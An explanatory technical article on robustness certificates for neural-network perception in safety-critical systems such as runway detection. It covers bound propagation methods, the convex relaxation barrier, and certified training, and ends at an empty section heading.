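# Robustness certificates for deep perception in safety-critical robots

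## What is a robustness certificate?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every disturbed input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most two grey levels in each pixel, and "acceptable" might mean that the label stays the same. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that a trained network can give a different answer, often with high confidence, after its input is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

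The problem becomes serious when a machine acts on the answer. Aircraft, cars and mobile robots can contain a perception module, which turns sensor data such as images or lidar points (laser distance readings) into labels, boxes, distances or poses (positions with orientations). Even if the module has high average accuracy on test images, that average doesn't show which individual images it will fail on. A certificate partly provides this information for a limited set of images. It is much narrower than regulatory certification, which approves an aircraft or a car for use, and is at most one piece of evidence for that approval.

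*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that takes a camera image and outputs whether the runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach or break it off. (A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface.) More complete landing systems also estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. In the design that *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) adopts, one network draws a box around the runway, a second stage locates the runway's corners inside the box, and a third computes the aircraft's pose from the corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that errors in the first stage affect the later ones. The definitions in this section need only the yes-or-no network, and a delivery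 robot could use the same kind of network to detect obstacles.

### The formal problem

Write the image as a list x of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one for each pixel. The network f turns x into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A certification problem then consists of the network with its weights frozen, the input x, a perturbation set B(x) containing the altered inputs to cover, and a specification, the condition that the output must meet. The claim to prove is that the specification holds for every x′ in B(x). If y is the true class, the usual specification for a classifier is that y keeps the highest score, or

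$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} \left( f_y(x') - f_k(x') \right) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

The difference in the parentheses is the margin. Li, Xie and Li (2020) put the problem in this form in *SoK*, a survey of the field. It reduces a claim about infinitely many images to a claim about one number, the smallest margin in the set. Networks that output a quantity need a different specification. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, requires the prediction to stay within a fixed tolerance of the true value. For example, a network's estimate of the distance to the runway might have to be within 50 metres of the true distance. Much of this literature comes from computer security and is written in terms of an adversary who picks x′, but the mathematics doesn't require an adversary, and the same set can describe sensor noise.

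Most work takes B(x) to be a ball around x, and the shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

A camera with 256 grey levels records an image of 32 × 32 pixels, so n = 1,024. The l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 around this image contains every image in which each pixel is within two levels of the original, even if all 1,024 pixels change at once. Unless some pixels are close to pure black or white, the ball contains 5^1024 different images that the camera could record. That is more than 10^715, too many to test one by one. Shifting every pixel by two levels gives an l2 distance of 2/255 × √1024, or 64/255. The l2 ball of that radius contains the evenly shifted image, but it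 also contains an image in which one pixel changes by 64 levels and the rest stay the same.

### Proof and search

An attack is a search for a counterexample, an x′ in B(x) that breaks the specification. The standard attack on neural networks, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how to change each pixel to lower the margin, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back into B(x) if it has left, and repeats. A counterexample disproves the claim, and anyone can check it by running the image through the network. But a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because a better search might have succeeded.

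Once exact methods could handle small networks, researchers could measure how much PGD misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this with classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For one classifier, at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, PGD found a wrong label somewhere in the ball for 4.11% of test images, while the true figure was 4.38%. For a network with the same architecture at radius 0.4, PGD found one for 39.22%, while the true figure was 48.98%, so the network looked almost ten percentage points more robust than it was. Several published defences were similarly thought to be robust because they had been tested against weak attacks, until stronger attacks broke them.

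A certificate gives a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. Suppose the runway image has a margin of 1.4, and a calculation proves that no image in the ball can lower it by more than 1.1. The smallest margin is then at least 0.3, and the label holds for all 10^715 images. Suppose instead that a cruder calculation on the same network allows for a drop of 1.9. The lower bound is then −0.5, which doesn't show whether the label holds, because the network may be fragile or the bound may be too loose. An attack can give only an upper bound. If it finds an image in the ball with a margin of 0.4, the smallest margin lies between −0.5 and 0.4.

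### Soundness, completeness and confidence

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never declares a false property proven. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not verified" is sound. A complete verifier also proves or refutes every property it is given, if it has enough time. An incomplete one may answer "not verified" without finding a counterexample, which leaves open whether the network is robust. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that it can settle more queries when given more time.

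The scoring rule in the annual competition for these tools shows that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or refutation, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to provide an input that causes it.

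A deterministic verifier never certifies an input that is not robust, but a probabilistic verifier is sound only with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, for example, it would issue at most one false certificate per thousand non-robust images on average. These errors come from the verifier's random sampling and do not depend on how likely the disturbance is.

The specification itself can also be probabilistic. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents a tool that keeps testing until it can prove a probabilistic property, for instance that only a small share of the images in B(x) change the label. The tool works on large networks without access to their internals. Its guarantee is weaker than a certificate for all of B(x), because the small share may include a harmful image.

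Rounding can also make a certificate unsound. Proofs tend to assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds every number. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a toy example with two tiny weights of opposite sign, whose label flips as the input crosses zero. Rounding led an earlier certifier to compute a Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs) of exactly 0 for the margin. A constant of 0 would mean that the margin never changes, which would justify a certificate of any size. A safe bound on the constant is about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

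Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the arithmetic on the deployed machine. These networks fooled every verifier tested. They were designed to deceive, so the result is weak evidence of how often an honestly trained runway classifier would be wrongly certified. It matters more for a manufacturer who buys a network from a supplier.

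### From one image to a test set

If a proof succeeds for a small ball, one can try a larger one. The certified radius is the size of the largest perturbation set around an input that a method can prove safe. It depends on the method as well as the network, and it can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest real counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) reports an average certified l-infinity radius of 0.0247, about 6 grey levels, for a small digit classifier, while attacks needed 0.0856 on average, about 22 levels. The true average distance to the nearest counterexample lies between these two values. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances for small networks of this kind and found that the best certified l-infinity radius was less than half the true value, so a good part of the gap on those networks came from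 loose proofs.

For a whole test set, engineers usually fix the size of B(x) and count. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly and for which the verifier also finds a proof. Suppose the runway network goes through 100 labelled test images with this result:

| Outcome at the chosen size of B(x) | Images |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong label before any disturbance | 20 |
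| Correct label, certificate found | 60 |
| Correct label, attack succeeds | 15 |
| Correct label, neither proof nor counterexample | 5 |

Ordinary accuracy is 80% and certified accuracy is 60%. The true robust accuracy, meaning the share of images that keep their correct label throughout B(x), is at least 60% because a sound verifier has certified that share. It is at most 65% because 20 images are misclassified even without perturbation and 15 have counterexamples. The five undecided images account for the gap between these bounds. A better verifier might certify some of them and a stronger attack might refute others, but neither can change the results for the 60 certified images or the 15 with counterexamples.

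In practice, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy ranges from zero to very wide. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether one MNIST network was robust at radius 0.1 on every test image, so they could report its robust accuracy as exactly 95.62%. For another network at the same radius, with a limit of 20 minutes per image, they could only bound it between 69.19% and 85.64%. A different verifier certified 372 of the images on which theirs timed out. Certificates from several sound methods can be combined.

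A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence of fragility. One network in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) resisted PGD well, but its certified bound was far from its measured result under attack. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found especially wide gaps for some normally trained networks and none for networks trained for certification.

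A verifier should be both tight and scalable. A tight verifier produces bounds close to the true worst case, so it leaves few robust images undecided. A scalable one keeps time and memory use manageable as networks and images grow. No known method fully achieves both for arbitrary networks, because exact checking is NP-complete and every known algorithm for it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the exact radius, so approximation is hard too. Engineers with a large camera network must therefore choose between a fast method that may certify almost nothing and a tight one that may not finish.

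### What one certificate leaves open

A certificate for one image covers only that image's neighbourhood. An aircraft on approach moves tens of metres a second, so the next camera image will generally differ by more than two grey levels in at least one pixel, which puts it outside the ball. Bougacha and colleagues define an operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work) that runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold and includes sideways deviations of up to 3° and headings up to 24° off the runway's direction. Their dataset samples this domain with about 110,000 images. Certifying all of them would still leave the views in between uncovered, so guarantees for unseen images need a further argument.

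A certificate does not show that the network's answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the current class is right. A network that outputs "runway" for every image has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, and its certified accuracy would be 50% on a test set with runways in half the images. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, but computing it requires labelled images. In flight there are no labels, so a certificate computed on a live image proves only that nearby images would receive the same output. Even an image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". That warning is fair for certificates used as live alarms, but it applies less to certificates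 used as evidence gathered before deployment on labelled data.

A certificate also gives no guarantee for disturbances outside its set, including some that are small in a different norm. An l2 certificate of radius r guarantees protection against l-infinity changes only up to r/√n, which is r/32 for the small image above and r/1024 for a greyscale image of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Norm balls are also a poor description of camera motion. A slight rotation moves the runway's edge across the image and can change a pixel there from dark asphalt to white paint. An l-infinity ball large enough to include that change also includes a lot of noise that no camera would record, and the proof must hold for all of it.

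Durand and colleagues instead built the perturbation set from the camera's movement. For their runway network, which they had trained without any robustness objective, they certified 16% of test images under shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% under rotations of up to 1°. Some of the remaining images may have failed certification because the method's bounds are loose, rather than because the network errs on them. The method encloses each pixel's possible values between linear bounds, which also admit some images that no such movement would produce.

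## How are a network's outputs bounded, and why are the bounds loose?

A verifier gets its lower bound on the margin by sending the whole perturbation set through the network instead of a single image. The exact set of outputs is usually too complicated to describe, so at each layer the verifier replaces it with a relaxation, a set or function that encloses the network's true behaviour and is easier to bound. A proof about the relaxation therefore also holds for the network. But the relaxation also includes outputs that the network can't produce, and one of those may break the specification even when no real output does.

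Most networks in this literature alternate two steps. The first is linear and computes weighted sums z = Wx + b of the previous layer's values x (a convolution is one example). In the second, each neuron applies an activation function to its own sum. The most common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A very small network is enough to show where the slack comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

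$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The largest possible y is 2, and the smallest is 0. When both sums are positive, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, y equals that sum, which is also at most 2. A verifier that can't find the maximum by inspection has to compute an upper bound on y another way.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If a layer has weights W and biases b, and its input intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r, then its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both ends of each interval to get the next layer's input intervals.

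In the example, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, and the bound on y is 4. Each interval is exact on its own. One input makes x₁ + x₂ equal to 2 and another makes x₁ − x₂ equal to 2, but the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1. The bound of 4 adds two maxima that can't occur together, because the intervals don't record that both sums contain the same x₂.

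More layers loosen the bounds further. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. Intervals bound the output between −56 and 32, while an exact solver finds a range from −33 to 18.89. The intervals for the first layer's sums are again exact, so the looseness starts in the second layer, where one neuron's interval reaches 32 although its true maximum is 20.

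Interval bounds need only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run of the network and two numbers per neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds can be weak for general networks but become tight if training takes them into account. A later section covers this kind of training.

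### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation encloses the output between two linear functions of the input, so it can keep track of shared inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* introduced one version, CROWN. According to *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024), DeepPoly, another widely used version, is algorithmically equivalent to CROWN.

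The linear steps need no approximation. For ReLU, suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's sum z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided ("unstable" in the literature), and the graph of ReLU has a kink inside the range. The smallest convex region around that graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge gives

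$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The two lower edges are ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Linear bound propagation uses only one lower line per neuron, so it replaces both edges with the line az, where the slope a can be any value from 0 to 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU by its upper line if the coefficient in front is positive, and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It writes out the sums in terms of the layer before, collects terms, and repeats until only the inputs remain. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1, and

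$$y \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

Now x₂ cancels, as it does in the network itself, which removes one unit of slack. The other unit remains because each upper line has to stay above ReLU for every z between −2 and 2. Together, the two lines therefore give a bound that holds over a whole square of pairs (z₁, z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. That square includes the pair (2, −2), which would need x₂ = 2, a value outside the input range. Allowed inputs produce only the pairs in a diamond with half the square's area, and an upper bound on y only has to hold on that diamond.

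The last step is easy for an image as well, because it needs no optimisation solver. If the backward pass ends with a linear lower bound A·x + d on the margin, the smallest value of that bound over an l-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀ is A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's coefficients.

### Choosing the lower slope

Unlike the upper bound on y, the lower bound uses the neurons' lower lines. If both lines have slope a, then y ≥ a(x₁ + x₂) + a(x₁ − x₂) = 2ax₁, which can be as low as −2a. CROWN sets a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the upper and lower lines. Here u = |l|, so a = 1 and the lower bound is −2, which is looser than the bound of 0 from plain intervals.

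The rule judges each neuron separately, while the best slope depends on how later layers use that neuron's output. α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, write it as a recursion. Let φₖ(c) be the proven lower bound on c·x over all values x that layer k can output. Then

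$$\varphi_k(c) = \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \; \varphi_{k-1}\!\left(W^{\top} g(\alpha)\right) + b^{\top} g(\alpha) + h(\alpha),$$

where g(α) and h(α) are the slopes and offsets of the lines that replace the ReLUs. In the example the optimiser moves a to 0 and recovers the exact lower bound of 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimiser early costs some tightness and never soundness.

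CROWN's simple rule raised the average certified radius on larger networks by 19% to 26% over an older method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN also handles smooth S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid by using tangents and chords as the two lines, which takes roughly 20% more computation.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope represents every neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that each run from −1 to 1. Neurons share these variables, so x₂ can cancel here too. An undecided ReLU adds a new variable for the band between two parallel lines, which are z/2 and z/2 + 1 in the example. This gives y = 1 + x₁ + e₁/2 + e₂/2, where e₁ and e₂ are the new variables, so y is bounded between −1 and 3. The lower bound is loose because the lower line must be parallel to the upper one, which fixes its slope at 1/2.

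Like a zonotope, a star set uses shared variables, but it adds linear constraints on them, so it can represent the full triangle, including both lower edges. Computing a bound then requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values.

| Method | Range proven for y | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | One forward pass, two numbers per neuron |
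| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | One forward pass, one coefficient per neuron and shared variable |
| CROWN, default slope | −2 to 3 | One backward pass from every layer |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | The same passes for every optimisation step |
| Star set with triangles | 0 to 3 | Linear programs for the neurons' ranges |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

CROWN needs the bounds l and u for each neuron before it can draw the lines, and it gets them by running the backward procedure from every hidden layer in turn. Its running time therefore grows with the square of the depth and is O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons, whereas exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on a single processor core to bound the outputs of a network with over 10,000 neurons.

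Memory can be the tighter limit. A backward pass between two layers of 10,000 neurons each involves 100 million coefficients, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. An early convolutional layer in a camera network might have 64 channels of 512 × 512 values, or 16.8 million neurons, and the full table of coefficients between two such layers would take over a petabyte. Tools can avoid building the full table by exploiting the local structure of convolutions, processing neurons in batches, or using intervals for some layers. Using intervals saves the most memory but loosens the bounds the most.

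### Why the slack grows

The upper line is furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l), or 1 in the example. If l and u both double, the gap doubles and the area of the triangle quadruples. A neuron contributes no gap if the verifier has determined the sign of its input, so the number of neurons with undetermined signs matters more than the total number.

The looseness compounds with depth. Each layer's ranges come from relaxations of the layers before it, so slack in early layers widens the ranges in later ones. Wider ranges leave more neurons undecided and give each of them a larger triangle, which adds more slack. A larger perturbation set widens the ranges from the first layer onward.

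In a wide layer, the bound on each sum includes the slack from all the neurons that feed it, as though they could all take their worst values at once. The box around the true set of values also fits less tightly as width grows. Chiu and colleagues give the example of an n-dimensional ball, where the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 100 times as far for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

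CROWN's results on MNIST show the effect of depth. The average certified l-infinity radius was 0.0258 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.0100 for one with four. Some of that drop may be a real loss of robustness, since the two networks were trained separately and their exact radii are unknown.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proves a limit on how much slack better lines or a better solver can remove. The limit applies to every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex region over the neuron's range. For ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle, so no method of this type can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron and the tightest ranges that such programs can supply.

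Some verifiers had worked with the dual problem, which weights violations of each of the network's equations by a multiplier, and searched for the multipliers that give the best bound. The proof shows that this dual has exactly the same optimum as the triangle program (for ReLU and most other common activations), even though one can write it without relaxing the original problem. In the two-input network the optimum is 3, so no choice of slopes or multipliers can lower the bound to 2.

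The theorem establishes a shared limit but not how far that limit is from the exact answer. To measure the gap, the same group solved the linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. For one normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, an exact method with a time limit put the error under attack between 10.16% and 13.48% at an l-infinity radius of 0.02. A fast method from the same family as CROWN could only prove that the error was at most 35.11%, and the optimal triangle bound lowered this to 26.41%. So about half of the error that even the best possible method of this kind could not rule out did not exist.

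The result depends heavily on training. For a network of the same shape trained with such a relaxation in its objective, the true error at radius 0.1 was 14.45% and the optimal triangle bound was 17.24%. The barrier is a serious problem for someone who must verify a network without changing it, but much less so for someone who can retrain it.

### Getting past the barrier

The limit applies to relaxations that treat ReLU as a function of one number, its sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids the limit by relaxing ReLU together with the sum that feeds it, still one neuron at a time. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, so the verifier has to search for the useful ones.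 On the test networks, even the fast version of this method beat the strongest possible method subject to the limit.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly. On the diamond of pairs that real inputs can produce,

$$\text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2) \le 1 + \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2}.$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal at the diamond's four corners, and the left side is convex, so the inequality holds throughout the diamond. The right side equals 1 + x₁, so the bound on y is again 2. The two separate upper lines add up to 2 + (z₁ + z₂)/2, which is 1 more than the right side.

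The difficulty with joint bounds is the number of possible groups of neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that computing joint bounds for all neurons adds a lot of running time, and proposes computing them only for a small subset. It picks the subset with heuristics that verifiers already use to decide which neurons to split into cases. Splitting a neuron means bounding the network once with z ≥ 0 and once with z ≤ 0, because ReLU is exactly linear in each case.

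A cutting plane, such as the joint inequality above, is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies and that removes part of the relaxation. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, combines optimised linear bounds and case splitting with two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. How much the cuts help depends on the problem. In Chiu and colleagues' tests with l2 balls, BICCOS certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, which splits cases without cuts. That gain is small, but it doesn't tell us much about l-infinity balls, for which most of these methods were built.

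Semidefinite programs describe h = ReLU(z) by the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and replace the products of variables with entries of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never negative. The matrix links neurons within a layer, so it can keep information that a box discards. The resulting bounds are among the tightest known for l2 balls, although the triangle is tighter in some cases, such as when a layer has a single neuron. Semidefinite programs are computationally impractical above about 10,000 neurons, according to Chiu and colleagues, whereas linear bound propagation scales to millions.

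*SDP-CROWN* (2025) brought part of this tightness into the backward pass of linear bound propagation. The lines need to hold only on the part of the box inside a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. For a ball centred on zero, the relaxation is exactly tight and improves on the ordinary one by at most a factor of √n. The gains are smaller in networks that were not kept smooth during training. A weight matrix generally tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid drawn around the tilted one can include a lot of empty space.

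Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method keeps the tilted shape and also lets the optimiser choose the slopes freely. It replaces the full semidefinite constraint with a simpler condition that implies it, so the bound stays sound. The table shows results for one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at an l2 radius of 32/255. Training had not limited this network's Lipschitz constant.

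| Method | Images certified | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8 s |
| BICCOS | 13.5% | 123 s |
| Affine-image method | 39.5% | 25 s |
| Affine-image method with case splitting | 49% | 49 s |
| Upper limit from PGD attacks | 63.5% | |

α-CROWN, the default tool for l-infinity balls, certifies almost nothing in the first row. On networks with a small Lipschitz constant, the new method gained only 2 to 11.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN. The table is good evidence of how tight the bounds are, but all of these networks are small compared with those in a robot's camera system, so it is weak evidence of how well the methods scale.

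### Attention and softmax

Many newer vision networks are transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them in a step called attention. For each pair of patches, the network computes a score as the dot product of two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights e^(sᵢ)/Σe^(sⱼ), which are positive and sum to 1. The output for each patch is a weighted average over all patches.

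The products are harder to relax than ReLU because both factors depend on the image. If two factors each range from −1 to 1, any plane that lies above their product on the whole square must be at least 1 at the centre, where the product is 0. The gap for ReLU on the same range is only 1/2. There are also many products to relax, since a single attention unit computes 38,416 scores for an image of 196 patches and each score is a sum of many products.

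Bounding softmax weights separately loses the dependency between them, much as in the two-neuron example. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The weights always sum to 1, but the separate bounds allow a sum as high as 1.76. This error carries over to the bounds on any average the layer computes with these weights.

Shao and colleagues tightened the softmax bounds by adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1. They used the tighter bounds to certify a vision transformer that reads text in photographs, such as number plates, and believed this was the first certificate for a vision transformer. Cutting the image into patches and projecting them is equivalent to a convolution, and the position codes are added constants, so neither needs a relaxation. α,β-CROWN now supports transformers too, and it can split cases on nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

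### Bounds that hold only with a stated confidence

The "tightened" bounds of Marzari and colleagues are probabilistic, whereas all the bounds so far are deterministic, apart from the rounding errors described earlier. Their method runs random inputs from the perturbation set through the network and estimates l and u from the spread of values at each neuron. The estimated ranges are narrower than proven ones, so fewer neurons are undecided and the triangles are smaller. An ordinary linear method then computes the final bound from these ranges.

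The method starts from a classical result on tolerance limits. For example, if 459 inputs are drawn at random, then with 99% confidence, at most 1% of the input set gives a neuron a value above the largest one observed. This doesn't limit how far above it those values can go, so the method adds a correction from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. At a confidence of at least 99%, it certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from deterministic verifiers.

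A bound estimated from random samples needs care when the input is an image. A neuron that adds 1,024 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1, can reach 1,024. If the changes are random and independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 18, so random sampling will practically never find a value above 100. An attacker can reach the maximum by setting every change to 1. The method's correction has to estimate that maximum from samples far below it, and its confidence level is only as reliable as the statistical assumptions behind the estimate. Marzari and colleagues offer the method as a complement to formal proof, for queries that deterministic verifiers cannot resolve.

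## How are networks trained so that they can be certified cheaply?

Two networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to certify. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, includes two digit classifiers tested at an l-infinity radius of 0.1. One was trained adversarially, which means each training image was replaced with an attacked version of it. It labels 99.47% of clean (undisturbed) test images correctly and 98.97% under attack, but a verifier with 1,000 seconds per image couldn't certify any of the first ten. The other was trained on interval bounds. Its clean accuracy is 0.6 percentage points lower, at 98.87%, and its accuracy under attack is 98.27%. Its certified accuracy is 98.26%, so nearly every image that resists the attack is also proven robust.

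Engineers have two main ways to get networks that can be certified with little computation. They can train the network to minimise a bound on its worst-case loss, or build it from layers that limit its Lipschitz constant. Colour photographs are a much harder case than digits.

### Training on interval bounds

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If mₖ is the margin of the true class y over class k, the loss for one image is

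$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-m_k}\Big),$$

which is close to zero when every margin is large. A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the perturbation set, but computing the largest loss in the set is as hard as exact verification. An attack such as PGD finds one bad image in the set, and the loss on that image, L_adv, is at most the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound on each margin. Putting those bounds into the formula in place of the margins gives a loss, L_ver, that is at least the worst-case loss.

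The runway image discussed earlier has a margin of 1.4. An attack found a margin of 0.4, and a crude calculation gave a lower bound of −0.5. The image's ordinary loss is 0.22, L_adv is 0.51 and L_ver is 0.97, so the worst-case loss is between 0.51 and 0.97. Adversarial training lowers L_adv but does not address harmful images that the attack missed. IBP training lowers L_ver, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

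Training software can differentiate the interval calculation as it does an ordinary pass through the network. Since a layer turns half-widths r into |W|r, the optimiser can reduce L_ver by moving the class scores apart or by shrinking the weights that widen the intervals. Narrower intervals make the trained network easy to check with the same calculation, which takes little compute.

Training can't start at the full radius. With the usual random starting weights for ReLU networks, a layer with 1,024 inputs makes the intervals about 36 times as wide, so a few layers make the bounds useless. The original method therefore raised the radius from zero over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to L_ver. Later versions shortened this schedule with a specialised initialisation, an extra regularisation term and batch normalisation, which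 rescales the values in each layer.

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used IBP training to reach 70.2% clean accuracy and 50.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 49.5% and certified accuracy was 32.0%. Ordinary networks can exceed 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from the slack in the intervals. L_ver penalises outputs inside the intervals even if no image in the ball can produce them, so training moves the network away from useful weights to rule out impossible attacks.

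### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods reduce this penalty by using interval bounds for only part of the loss. SABR, a method from 2023, first runs an attack. It then computes interval bounds over a small box of radius λε, centred as close to the attacked image as possible while staying inside the ball of radius ε. The loss equals L_adv at λ = 0, where the box shrinks to the attacked image, and L_ver at λ = 1, where the box fills the ball. For values in between, the loss may be lower than the true worst case, because the box can miss the worst image. The final certificate is still sound, because a sound verifier checks the whole ball after training.

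De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a simpler mixture works at least as well. Their MTL-IBP loss (MTL stands for multi-task learning) is

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}},$$

with α between 0 and 1. For the runway image and α = 0.1, this gives 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.56. They also tested a version that mixes the margins before computing the loss, and another that mixes the logarithms of the two losses. All three performed well, and they concluded that being able to move smoothly between L_adv and L_ver matters more than the exact formula. They also found that a value of α that approximates the worst-case loss more closely doesn't necessarily give a better network.

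The best α depends on the verifier that will check the network. Raising α lowers clean accuracy but lets a weaker verifier certify the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN alone, without splitting any query into cases. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

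| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified by CROWN alone | Correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

With a fast verifier, plain IBP certifies the most images. The original publications report certified accuracies of 62.84% for SABR and 63.24% for MTL-IBP, but they used complete verifiers based on branch and bound, which splits a query into cases and bounds each one. So the newer methods recovered a lot of clean accuracy partly by moving work from training to verification. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should return to networks that are quick to verify, rather than certify a few more images by allowing longer time limits. That seems right for robotics, where engineers may have to repeat the verification every time they retrain the network.

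### Why looser bounds can train better networks

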